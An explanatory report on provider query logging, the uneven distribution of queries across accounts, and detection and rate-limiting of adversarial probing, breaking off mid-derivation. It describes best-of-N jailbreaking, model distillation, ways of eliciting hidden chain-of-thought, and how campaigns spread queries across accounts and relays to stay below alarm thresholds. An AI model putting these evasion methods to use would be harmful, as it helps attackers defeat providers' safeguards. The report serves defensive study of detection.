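# How queries are distributed across users of AI models, and how adversarial probing is detected

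## What a provider sees, and what counts as probing

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest AI models on servers, and people use them remotely by sending text and getting text back. Each request is called a query. Some queries come from people typing into a chat window, and others come from software through an application programming interface (API). A few users send a large share of all queries, while most send few. Some people query a model repeatedly to find a way past its safeguards or to copy it, which is called adversarial probing. Providers try to detect this without disrupting other users.

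A provider often can't tell from a single query whether someone is probing its model. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a prompt that casts the model as an expert data analyst and asks for insights based on real data, with the full reasoning shown. Any analyst might write that prompt. But when variations on it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, Anthropic concludes that somebody is copying the model. Because the evidence is in the repetition, a provider's chance of finding it depends on which queries it has kept records of.

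### What the logs hold

A query leaves two kinds of record. The first is content, which consists of the prompt, the answer, and the results of any automatic classifiers run on them. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain all of these, and that it normally keeps the logs for up to 30 days. The second is everything about the query except its text. OpenAI calls this system data, which includes account information, usage statistics and billing.

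A provider can use the second kind of data to work out which account sent a query, when, who paid, and how long the text was in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). This kind also includes network and device data. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' policies, Anthropic's January 2026 privacy policy for its consumer services covers device identifiers and locations inferred from internet addresses. Roughly speaking, a provider learns what somebody wants from the text and uses the other data to help identify them. Anthropic used internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and timing to trace groups of accounts to particular companies.

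Business customers can often opt out of having their content recorded. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request, which matters to banks, hospitals and law firms with duties of confidentiality. Classifiers still check each interaction as it happens, but OpenAI cannot compare one interaction with the next. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) concedes that this is a real loss, because harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. Its examples include repeated probing of safeguards and coordination across accounts.

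Anthropic responded to the same problem by restricting the opt-out. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect in June 2026, requires 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models. In August, OpenAI announced that it was testing a system called Private Safety Processing, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two approaches. In OpenAI's design, the content stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert.

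Anthropic has since announced a similar scheme. Under its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud account while automated systems analyse a rolling window of it. Both companies think detection needs a record of past traffic, and both are willing to let the customer hold it. Neither explained in its announcement how a detector would compare traffic across customers when each holds its own data, though detecting a campaign that spans several customers requires that comparison. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations may temporarily use zero retention with the company's most capable generally available models, so the content of some traffic to those models is still not kept for later review.

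Cloud platforms create a different gap in what developers can see. Many businesses reach a model through a service such as Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, runs those models in accounts that the developers cannot enter, and the developers have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and completions. AWS runs its own classifiers and says it may compile the resulting metrics and share them with developers. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it also reserves the right to store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances. Even where Anthropic requires retention, Bedrock customers' data stays with AWS, so the text of an actor who used both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API would be split between two companies.

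Relays are services that forward their own customers' requests to another provider's model. A relay looks to the provider like one customer, or like many unconnected ones if it runs many accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes third-party aggregators that automatically obscure user metadata. In such cases the provider still gets the text but loses the link to whoever wrote it.

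| How the query arrives | What the model's developer has of the text | Whom the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, on default settings | Prompt and answer, typically for up to 30 days | The account holder |
| Directly, with zero retention | Nothing after the request, beyond a safety signal | The account holder |
| Through Amazon Bedrock | No direct access; perhaps classifier metrics from AWS | The customer's account is with AWS |
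| Through a relay | Prompt and answer, as for any direct customer | The relay, but not the relay's customer |

### What probers want

Some probers want a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. Finding one usually takes many attempts because a model's response depends on small details of wording. In most products it also depends partly on chance, so the same prompt can be refused once and answered the next time. One technique that relies on this is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which, as Anthropic describes it, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work.

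A safeguard that blocks 99 of every 100 attempts may still fail against someone who keeps trying variations. If each variation had a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of N variations succeeds would be 1 − 0.99^N, or about 63 per cent for 100 variations and 95 per cent for 300. These figures are only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and a safeguard that catches one wording will tend to catch similar ones. This kind of search shows up in the logs as repetition, but a person who already has a working jailbreak, perhaps from somebody else, may need only one query, which leaves no repetition to find.

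Other probers want the model itself. Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or its parameters by querying it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, set out the usual version formally. The attacker can send a prompt x to the target model M and read its answer M(x), but cannot look inside, and has a budget of B queries. From N queries, with N no larger than B, the attacker builds a dataset

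D = {(x₁, M(x₁)), …, (x_N, M(x_N))}

and trains a second model M′ to make the sum of L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)) over the whole dataset as small as possible. L is a loss function, a measure of how far the copy's answer is from the original's. Each query buys one training example, and a model needs a lot of examples to learn anything broad. That is where the volume comes from. The volume needed is not fixed, however. Zhao and colleagues report that early techniques took millions of queries and that newer ones choose prompts that reveal more per query, which makes an attack harder to notice before it has finished.

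Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and most of it is unremarkable. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, calls the practice adversarial when an outsider does it covertly or indirectly, often in breach of the developer's terms. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raises a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because the copy can pick up the original's abilities without its safeguards.

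Distillation imitates a model's behaviour without recovering its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Zhao and colleagues treat parameter recovery as a separate, harder attack that is most concerning when a model runs on a phone or other device the attacker can physically access. They judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, though an attacker may recover some of them. Imitation is the likelier threat to a large model that runs on the provider's own servers.

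A third target is hidden reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and companies typically hide the full text from users. This text is valuable training data because it shows how the model reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an actor can try to get it by asking for worked reasoning on hard scientific problems, giving the model a candidate chain of thought to criticise and improve, or having it grade another model's output and explain the grading in full. Anthropic has seen prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result is a reconstruction that may not match the model's original reasoning, but it can still be useful for training.

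All of this also has innocent uses, which the Forum acknowledges makes detection hard. For example, a student might ask for the working of a proof, or a software team might have a model grade its chatbot's replies and give reasons. Whether a query is part of adversarial distillation depends on how the answer is used afterwards, which the provider can't see, so the provider always has to infer the purpose from the traffic.

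### Accounts and actors

Providers count queries by account, which can be a login, an API key (the code that identifies a customer's software) or an organisation. They would like to count by actor, the person or organisation behind one or more accounts. Accounts and actors can fail to match in several ways.

One actor can hold many accounts, as in the documented extraction campaigns, and providers call accounts colluding when an actor uses several together for a single campaign. It is at least as common for many people to use one account. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may send all its users' queries under one key, and the US agencies describe premium subscriptions shared by whole teams of developers. A relay can combine the two, using many accounts to serve many unrelated customers. Sometimes the account holder isn't involved at all. Anthropic reports misuse that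 involved stolen enterprise credentials, where the account is in the victim's name.

Counting queries per account understates an actor's activity if the actor splits its queries across several accounts. If a thousand customers share one API key, the same count makes their ordinary use look like one very busy person, and closing the account cuts off all of them. Linkage is evidence from payment, network, device or timing data that accounts belong together.

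### Three levels of detection

A detector can work on one query, on one account, or on many accounts at once.

A classifier checks whether the text of a single query looks harmful. It needs no record of earlier queries, so it works under zero retention, and it can block an answer before the user gets it. It can catch an open request for a weapon design, but it would correctly let Anthropic's data-analyst prompt through, because nothing is wrong with that prompt on its own.

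In stateful detection, the provider keeps a record of an account's past queries and compares each new query with them instead of judging it alone. Three hundred rewordings of one refused request in an afternoon would stand out in such a record. To recognise rewordings, a detector needs a measure of similarity that does not depend on exact words. A common choice is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "How do I get into a locked car?" and "ways to open a vehicle without the key" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be similar.

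A detector usually outputs a flag, which marks a query or an account before any human review. Anthropic notes that human review still helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent accounts (or of periods without any campaign) that the detector flags, and on the base rate, which is the share of accounts that are adversarial. When the base rate is very low, even a detector with a small false-positive rate can flag more innocent accounts than adversarial ones.

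By comparing many accounts, a provider can look for a campaign that no single account reveals. It can examine what linked accounts are sending, or look for clusters of similar queries across accounts with no visible connection. The second approach may be the only one left when relays have stripped out the metadata, but harmless users also send similar queries. Thirty pupils with the same homework do so in one evening, as do the customers of an app that wraps every request in the same template. The US agencies want the comparison to extend across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, because the actors they describe deliberately spread their queries over several of these so that none sees the whole campaign.

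## How unevenly queries are distributed across users

To judge whether an account is probing its model, a provider needs to know what ordinary accounts send, and their query volumes vary widely. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot includes a coding agent that reads, writes and tests software on a developer's instructions. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, reports that in the first week of June 2026 the median user gave the agent 11 instructions, while a tenth of users gave it about 74 or more. The gap is wider on services sold to businesses, because one account may carry a whole company's traffic. A provider looking for an extraction campaign has to distinguish it from accounts that are very busy for ordinary reasons.

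### Measuring concentration

Suppose ten accounts send a total of 1,000 queries in a day. Nine of them send 10 each and the last sends 910. The typical account sends 10 queries, but a query picked at random from the log has a 91% chance of coming from the heavy account.

Feitelson, in *Metrics for Mass-Count Disparity*, describes this gap with two distributions. Applied to queries, the count distribution gives the share of accounts that send fewer than x queries, and the mass distribution gives the share of all queries that those accounts send. If f(t) is the density of accounts sending t queries, then

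F_c(x) = ∫₀ˣ f(t) dt

F_m(x) = ∫₀ˣ t·f(t) dt ÷ ∫₀^∞ t·f(t) dt

In the example, 90 per cent of accounts send fewer than 100 queries each, and together they send 9 per cent of the total. When the two distributions differ greatly, a few accounts send most of the queries.

Plotting the mass distribution against the count distribution gives the Lorenz curve, which economists use for wealth. L(q) is the share of queries that the lightest fraction q of accounts sends. If every account sent the same number, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between that diagonal and the curve, so it runs from 0 (all accounts equal) towards 1 (one account sends everything). It is 0.81 in the example.

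The top-p share, 1 − L(1 − p), is the share of queries that the most active fraction p of accounts sends. Here, the top 10 per cent send 91 per cent of queries. This measure is easier to interpret than the Gini coefficient, which reduces the whole Lorenz curve to one number. Two services can have the same Gini coefficient even if their largest accounts send very different shares of queries.

Feitelson adds measures that work on any data set without assuming a particular formula. The joint ratio generalises the 80/20 rule, so a ratio of 11/89 means that 11 per cent of items hold 89 per cent of the mass. N½ is the percentage of items, counting from the largest, needed to make up half the mass. W½ is the percentage of the mass that the smaller half of the items holds. In a 1993 survey of about 12 million files on Unix computers, the joint ratio was 11/89 and W½ was 1.52 per cent. N½ was 0.34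 per cent, which means that about one file in 300 took up half the disk space.

All of these numbers depend on the period measured. Feitelson also measured requests to the 1998 football World Cup website. In May, before the tournament began, 1.14 per cent of the site's files received half the requests. In one busy hour on 30 June, 0.48 per cent of the files received half the requests.

### What a Pareto distribution implies

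The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. It says that the share of accounts sending more than x queries is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, for x ≥ m,

where m is the smallest number that any account sends and a is an exponent that sets how quickly large accounts become rare. With a = 1.5, accounts above any given size are about 2.8 times as common as accounts above twice that size. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

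The top-p share follows in a few steps. The cutoff for the top fraction p is the x at which (m/x)^a = p, so

x_p = m·p^(−1/a).

The density of accounts is a·m^a·t^(−a−1). Accounts above a cutoff x therefore contribute, per account in the whole population,

∫ₓ^∞ t·a·m^a·t^(−a−1) dt = [a/(a−1)]·m^a·x^(1−a).

Setting x = m gives the average over all accounts, a·m/(a−1), which is finite only if a is above 1. Dividing the contribution above x by this average leaves (x/m)^(1−a). Putting in x_p for x gives the result:

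share sent by the top fraction p = p^(1−1/a).

| Exponent a | Share sent by the top 1% | Accounts needed for half the queries | Share sent by the lighter half | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 29% | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | about 22% | 12.5% | 21% | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | about 46% | 1.6% | 11% | 0.71 |

When the exponent a falls from 2 to 1.2, the share of queries sent by the top 1 per cent of users rises from a tenth to nearly half. Small errors in estimating a therefore produce large errors in the estimated concentration.

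When a is 2 or less, the distribution's variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is infinite. The variance computed from any real log is finite, but it doesn't settle as the sample grows. It tends to jump whenever a larger sample includes an account bigger than any before it. For a between 1 and 2, the mean does settle, but slowly. Its error shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−1/a), where n is the number of accounts. Halving the error takes eight times as many accounts at a = 1.5 and 64 times as many at a = 1.2, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

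Hardware and usage limits cap the number of queries an account can send, so the true variance is finite. But if the cap is far above what a typical account sends, the averages will be nearly as unstable as the theory predicts.

A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the query count follows a bell curve, can look much like a Pareto distribution over most of its range. It tends to appear when a quantity is the product of several varying factors, and an account's weekly total is roughly the number of sessions times instructions per session times queries per instruction. A log-normal distribution always has finite variance, and its tail eventually falls faster than any Pareto tail.

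Log-normal and Pareto distributions differ at the extremes. If the logarithm of queries per account has a standard deviation of 1.54 in a log-normal distribution, the top 1 per cent of accounts send about 22 per cent of queries, the same as in a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5. But the top one in 10,000 accounts would send about 1.5 per cent under the log-normal and 4.6 per cent under the Pareto. The lower half would send about 6 per cent under the log-normal and 21 per cent under the Pareto. A provider therefore can't tell which distribution it has from a published figure for the top 1 per cent.

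Measured data often fit neither curve over their whole range. Feitelson finds that a pure Pareto distribution with an exponent between 1 and 2 has rather low disparity, because its minimum item size is substantial. The smaller half of the Unix files held 1.52 per cent of the disk space, far below the 21 per cent in the table for a = 1.5. He attributes the strong disparity people often observe to some other distribution with a Pareto tail. This is a reason to measure the shares in query logs directly before fitting any curve.

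### Measured concentration on business platforms

The most uneven published distribution comes from Alibaba's cloud, which hosts models for businesses and developers. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) breaks the cloud's traffic down by client, which can be an end user or an application built on the service. Over 48 hours, 2,412 clients used one small general-purpose model, and the top 29 clients (1.2 per cent) sent 90 per cent of the requests.

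For DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, the top 10 of 25,913 clients sent half the requests. Xiang and colleagues describe this traffic as less skewed than the small model's, which is correct if skew is judged by the number of clients that dominate the traffic. By Feitelson's N½, which uses the share of clients instead, the DeepSeek-R1 traffic is more concentrated. Its top 10 clients are 0.039 per cent of the total, while even one of the small model's 2,412 clients is 0.041 per cent. This reversal comes mostly from the much larger number of light clients on DeepSeek-R1, so a top-p share can rise simply because more people try a service once.

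*KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of Alibaba traffic, using one representative day of each. Among customers who reached a model through an API, the most active 15 per cent of users sent 90 per cent of requests. Use of the company's chatbot and related consumer services was only moderately uneven. The most active 19 per cent of users sent half the requests, and the most active 72 per cent sent 90 per cent.

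One reason is that people type slowly. Someone who sent a message every minute for 16 hours would send 960 in a day. Wang and colleagues note that API customers often submit more than 10 requests a second, which would come to more than 864,000 over a full day.

Most of these figures cover a day or two. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers a full year, to April 2026, on a platform that hosts both public models and customers' own. The platform handled 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users, an average of about 19,400 each. Most users used only a few models and sent relatively few requests, so the average mostly reflects the heavy users. The data are public and include an anonymous identifier for every user, so outside researchers can compute the platform's Lorenz curve. They can also see how the curve changes with the length of the period, which is impossible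 with a one-day sample.

### Measured use of coding agents and chatbots

The Copilot traces cover far more people. Liu and colleagues analysed a sample of 3.2 million users of the coding agent in Microsoft's two main programming tools, all in US regions. These users had 13.5 million sessions and generated 761 million model calls, each of which counts as a query here. The paper doesn't report the heaviest users' share of the total, but it gives medians and 90th percentiles, which can be compared with averages calculated from the totals.

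| Per user, first week of June 2026 | Median | 90th percentile | Average | Average ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 2 | 8 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Instructions | 11 | 74 | 30 | 2.7 |
| Prompt tokens | 3.2 million | 38 million | 14 million | 4.4 |

The last column, a rough measure of skew, rises down the table. This would be expected if variation compounds at each step, because some people open more sessions, some do more in each session, and some give the agent much larger jobs.

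These numbers also put bounds on how concentrated consumption is. The lighter half of users consumed no more than 3.2 million prompt tokens each, so together they account for at most 11 per cent of the total. The heaviest tenth consumed at least 38 million each, so together they account for at least 27 per cent. Their real share is probably a good deal higher, but the percentiles stop at the 90th, so they don't show how much higher.

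The abstract gives a total of 95 trillion tokens, but the paper's summary of the data lists 44.9 trillion prompt tokens and only 39.3 billion completion tokens (those the model writes). The completion total works out at about 12,000 per user, which is impossible if the median user had 33,000. The prompt total is more believable, because 95.1 million instructions with an average of 582,500 prompt tokens each come to about 55 trillion, which is much closer to 44.9 trillion than to 95 trillion. Liu and colleagues also don't specify whether they sampled users or sessions. If they sampled sessions, every user's weekly count would be too low.

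ChatGPT has the largest population of chat users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 messages per user. Groups who signed up earlier consistently sent more messages per active user than later groups, and use grew within every group. These are averages over very large groups, so they don't show how evenly messages are distributed among users. The average would be 26 messages a week whether everyone sent 26 or a small minority sent hundreds.

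Public chat logs show how individuals behave, but they don't identify those individuals reliably. *WildChat* (2024) collected a million conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to record what they typed. It identifies users by hashed IP address rather than by account.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) looked at the WildChat conversations in which people asked for stories. Two per cent of users produced more than 80 per cent of these conversations. Keeping only one conversation per user reduced fiction's share of the data from 34 per cent to 7.1 per cent. A provider that used a random sample of these conversations to define "normal use" would mostly learn the habits of a few prolific users.

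Those writers may not all be individual people. Many people at a university or an office can share one internet address, and one person can appear under several by moving between home, a café and a library. *AI Fiction in the Wild* dealt with the second problem by merging addresses in the same location whose conversations were very similar, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. It treats the heaviest users as enthusiasts who generate fiction compulsively.

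*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which used a later and larger version of WildChat, dealt with the first problem by removing likely shared networks. It dropped every address with more than 161 conversations, or with more than three countries, states or languages. This removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, about 218 per address. Some of these addresses may well have belonged to the sort of enthusiast that *AI Fiction in the Wild* describes. The logs alone can't show whether a given address was a shared network or one such enthusiast, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* urges caution about its user-level results.

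WildChat also casts some doubt on the idea that chat use is only moderately uneven. But it ran for many months rather than a day, so it gathered many people who tried it once, and its free access may have attracted unusual users. The later version has sudden spikes in daily conversations and addresses, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excludes everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of what it describes as non-conversational activity. Wang and colleagues' trace is better evidence about an ordinary commercial chatbot, though it covers only one company on one day.

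| Source | Population and period | Unit | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 2,412 clients of a small model, 48 hours | Requests | Top 1.2% sent 90% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 25,913 clients of DeepSeek-R1 | Requests | Top 0.04% sent half |
| Wang and colleagues | API users, one day | Requests | Top 15% sent 90% |
| Wang and colleagues | Consumer chat users, one day | Requests | Top 19% sent half |
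| Liu and colleagues | 3.2 million coding-agent users, one week | Prompt tokens | Top 10% used at least 27% (calculated from the totals) |
| *AI Fiction in the Wild* | WildChat users who asked for fiction | Conversations | Top 2% had over 80% |

### Why some accounts send so much

Much of the volume comes from software that queries a model automatically. A coding agent, for example, queries the model for the next step, carries it out (by opening a file or running a test, say), sends back the result and repeats the process. Liu and colleagues found that the agent itself initiated 87 per cent of Copilot's model calls, an average of 6.6 for each user instruction.

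In about 9 per cent of instructions, the agent ran into repeated errors and kept retrying. These instructions typically took 36 calls, against a median of 4.5 overall. This appears in the logs as a burst of closely related queries from one account within a few minutes. A person rewording a refused request can leave a similar pattern, so a detector that looked only at repetition would have trouble telling the two apart.

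Business software produces steadier traffic. A company that uses a model to translate documents or sort customer messages writes its instructions once and sends them with every item. In Wang and colleagues' API trace, fewer than one request in a thousand continued an earlier conversation. Xiang and colleagues describe one large client of an image-reading model that sent only images of the same size, in requests built the same way, for 24 hours. An extraction campaign that generated its prompts from a template could look much like this.

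Some large accounts serve many people. The clients that Xiang and colleagues studied include chatbots that run on Alibaba's models, each with its own users. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the heaviest users in their data may be automated applications, proxy services (which relay requests), agents, or routers that choose a model for each request.

OpenRouter is a legitimate relay that offers hundreds of models from more than 60 providers through one interface, and it says it serves millions of developers and end users. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that some of OpenRouter's customers use shared organisational accounts. Prompts from different people can therefore be pooled twice, first in an organisation's account and then by OpenRouter, before they reach a developer such as Anthropic.

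Xiang and colleagues examined the four busiest clients of the small model over 48 hours. The number of requests each sent varied enough to reshape the whole service's traffic, but their other habits, including the typical length of their prompts and answers, stayed fairly stable. If this holds more widely, a change in what a large account sends would be stronger evidence for a detector than a change in how much it sends. However, four clients over two days are weak support for a general rule, and a new customer has no history to compare against.

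### Queries, tokens and cost

The ranking of accounts depends on whether the provider counts instructions or queries. The average Copilot user gave about 30 instructions in a week, close to the 26 messages of the average ChatGPT user. But the agent made most of the calls, turning those 30 instructions into roughly 240 queries. Copilot users are therefore far heavier users when the provider counts queries.

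Users differ more in how many tokens they consume than in how many instructions they give. Liu and colleagues sorted Copilot's users into five types by what they mostly did. "Readers", who use the agent to search and understand code, made up 42 per cent of users, and "deep-loop" users, who give it long jobs, made up 9 per cent. The median user in both groups gave six instructions in the week, but a typical instruction consumed 203,000 tokens for a reader and 1.1 million for a deep-loop user. For the 8 per cent of users who asked questions but never had the agent do anything, the figure was 23,000. A limit on tokens would therefore stop a typical deep-loop user much sooner than a typical reader, even though a limit on instructions would affect them equally.

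The choice of unit also affects what people appear to use a service for. Programming made up 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' sample. On OpenRouter, Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming grew from about 11 per cent of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50 per cent late in the year. Part of the gap exists because the services have different customers, as programmers increasingly use models through an API or a coding tool rather than a chat window. Counting tokens also widens the gap, because programming requests on OpenRouter routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, while the average for all requests was a little over 6,000.

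Cost differs again, because a provider doesn't do the same work for every token. When a prompt begins with text the model has just processed, the provider can reuse stored intermediate results, which is called caching. The median Copilot query had a prompt of 68,000 tokens, the median number of tokens from the cache was 63,000, and only about 5,000 needed fresh processing.

That saving was usually lost when a user came back after more than ten minutes, because the system had discarded the stored results and had to process nearly the whole prompt again. After a switch to a different model, only 8 per cent of the prompt on average came from the cache. One query sent after a lunch break can therefore require more new computation than several sent in quick succession before it. Nixon and colleagues found that writing the answer takes up most of the time a request needs, so an account that asks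 for long answers can also use a lot of computing time, even if its prompts are short.

The most useful unit for detecting probing depends on what the prober wants. A jailbreak search may involve repeated short attempts, so counting queries reveals it better than counting tokens. Someone copying a model's reasoning wants long outputs, which increase the number of completion tokens. That increase would be easy to miss among the prompt tokens in a coding agent's traffic, where the median query produced only 247 tokens of output.

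### What providers have not published

As far as public documents show, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published a Lorenz curve, a Gini coefficient or a top-1-per-cent share for queries to their main models, through either consumer subscriptions or APIs. The detailed shares above come from Alibaba and from volunteers' chat logs, and Copilot's published percentiles do not cover its heaviest users. Applying Alibaba's figures to another provider would be a guess, particularly since Alibaba's own workloads differ so much from one another.

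Some missing figures matter more for detection than the headline share. One is the distribution of cost per account, which would show whose use a provider has the most reason to limit. Another is the distribution of queries by actor, with linked accounts combined. Chatterji and colleagues expect ChatGPT to have somewhat more accounts than people, but they don't say who holds the extra accounts. Combining them would change little if they belong mostly to light users, but if a few actors hold thousands, the distribution by actor has a heavier tail than the distribution by account.

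A provider could release part of this distribution without exposing anybody's queries. If it announced a new limit on the number of queries and what percentage of subscribers the limit would affect, outsiders would learn one point on the distribution of queries per subscriber. They would also need to know what share of traffic those subscribers send to tell how concentrated the traffic is.

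## Rate limits, alarm thresholds and sampling under uneven use

In 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude subscriptions. VentureBeat reported that the limits would begin on 28 August and affect 5 per cent of users. That puts them near the 95th percentile of use, which gives outsiders one point on the usage distribution. Anthropic said some customers had been sharing accounts or reselling access, but a limit slows everyone who reaches it, whatever their reason. To find adversarial probing, a provider also has to decide how unusual an account must be before a detector flags it, and which queries its staff should read. Both decisions are harder when a few innocent accounts send most of the traffic.

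### The token bucket

Anthropic's API limits use the token bucket algorithm, according to *Rate limits*, a page of its developer documentation. The tokens in the bucket are permits to send queries, not the word fragments that models read, so they are called permits below. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Each account has a bucket that holds up to b permits.
2. The system adds r permits a second and discards any that don't fit.
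3. When a query arrives and the bucket holds a permit, the system removes one and runs the query.
4. If the bucket is empty, the system refuses the query and the account has to wait.

If the bucket held B permits t seconds ago and the account has sent no queries since, the bucket now holds B + rt permits, up to its capacity b, where r is the number of permits added per second. In any period of t seconds, the account can run at most b + rt queries, so r limits its long-run average rate and b limits its largest burst.

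Suppose r is one permit a second. With a capacity of 60, an account that has been idle can send 60 queries at once and another 60 over the next minute. With a capacity of 1, it has to space them a second apart. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a short burst can fail even if the account is well below 60 for the minute. To limit text instead of queries, the system removes permits according to the length of the prompt or answer.

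A quota is simpler. The system counts queries and resets the count at a fixed time, which for Google's daily quotas is midnight Pacific time. If no shorter limit applied, a customer with a quota of 1,000 queries a day could send 1,000 in the few minutes before midnight and another 1,000 in the few minutes after. Google's spending limits avoid this problem by using a rolling window that covers the previous ten minutes.

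### Limits that providers set

API providers usually apply several limits to each account at once. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists requests and tokens per minute and per day. Google has similar limits, while Anthropic counts input and output tokens separately. All three companies sort customers into tiers and raise the limits as an account builds a history.

| Provider and date | Spending cap, lowest standard paid tier | Spending cap, highest standard tier | What the highest tier requires |
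|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $500 a month | $200,000 a month | Usage history and good standing |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | $100 a month | $200,000 a month | $1,000 paid |
| Google, July 2026 | $250 | $20,000 to over $100,000 | $1,000 paid and 30 days since the first payment |

Tiers make a new account less useful to a prober. Anthropic may start new organisations in an Evaluation tier below the ones in the table, which it says is part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. Google's 30-day wait has a similar effect, because a prober can't skip it by paying more.

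The request limits are generous. Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4,000 requests a minute, which would allow a million queries in just over four hours. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, the limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute would increase that to about 42 hours. The $500 spending cap would probably stop the account much sooner, since a million queries would have to average $0.0005 each to stay within it.

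These limits mostly follow what a query costs to serve. Anthropic's input limits for current models don't count text read from cache, which makes up most of the prompt in a typical Copilot query. How much a prober gains from a query has little to do with that cost, since a short answer can reveal a working jailbreak while using almost none of the allowance.

Anthropic applies rate limits to a whole organisation and Google applies them to a project, so a customer can't raise its limits by creating more API keys. When an organisation serves many people, these shared limits don't cap each person's use. OpenAI doesn't limit its customers' individual users, so it advises customers to set limits for each user, and to consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds them.

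Subscriptions use longer windows. Anthropic's five-hour limit starts with a user's first message, and its weekly limit resets at a time assigned to the account. OpenAI suspended its five-hour limit for a few weeks in 2026. It restored the limit for ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 25 August, according to Android Authority. 9to5Mac quotes OpenAI as saying that the five-hour window smooths the load on its computers, which lets it keep the weekly allowance generous.

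Users can pay to exceed some of these limits. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that subscribers who turn on usage credits can continue past their allowance at API rates, and can set their monthly spending to unlimited. This helps a programmer with a deadline, but limits of this kind would do little to slow a well-funded extraction campaign.

### How long a campaign takes

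If an actor needs N queries and has K accounts, each limited to r queries a day, the time needed in days is

T = N/(K·r).

At 1,000 queries a day per account, one account needs 1,000 days to send a million queries, while 1,000 accounts need one day. When accounts have different limits, the combined daily rate is the sum of those limits instead of K·r, so new accounts in a low tier take longer to send the same number of queries than an equal number of established accounts with higher limits.

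Halving the per-account limit r doubles the time a campaign takes, unless the actor also doubles the number of accounts K. Ordinary customers can't add accounts in this way, so those who need more than the new limit have to cut back or pay more. Tightening the limit further would make the service useless to many businesses long before it stopped a campaign with hundreds of accounts.

To avoid detection, an actor has to keep each account below the volume that triggers an alarm, which may be far below the official limit. Sending N queries in T days at r queries per account per day takes K = N/(r·T) accounts. A million queries in 30 days takes 34 accounts at 1,000 a day, 334 at 100 a day and 3,334 at 10 a day. Lower alarm thresholds therefore mean the actor needs more accounts, which costs more if each one requires a payment method or an identity check. More accounts also give the provider more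 chances to link them.

Searching for a jailbreak takes far fewer queries than copying a model. At 1,000 queries a day, a single account could make the 300 attempts in the earlier illustration in about seven hours. Volume limits therefore barely affect jailbreak searches, though they can delay copying.

### Why the usual alarm rule fails

A common monitoring rule flags any value more than three standard deviations above the mean. If queries per account followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), 0.135 per cent of accounts would exceed that threshold, or about 13,500 in ten million.

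Now suppose that queries per account are log-normal, with a median of m and a standard deviation of σ for the logarithm. Then

mean = m·e^(σ²/2)

standard deviation = mean × √(e^(σ²) − 1).

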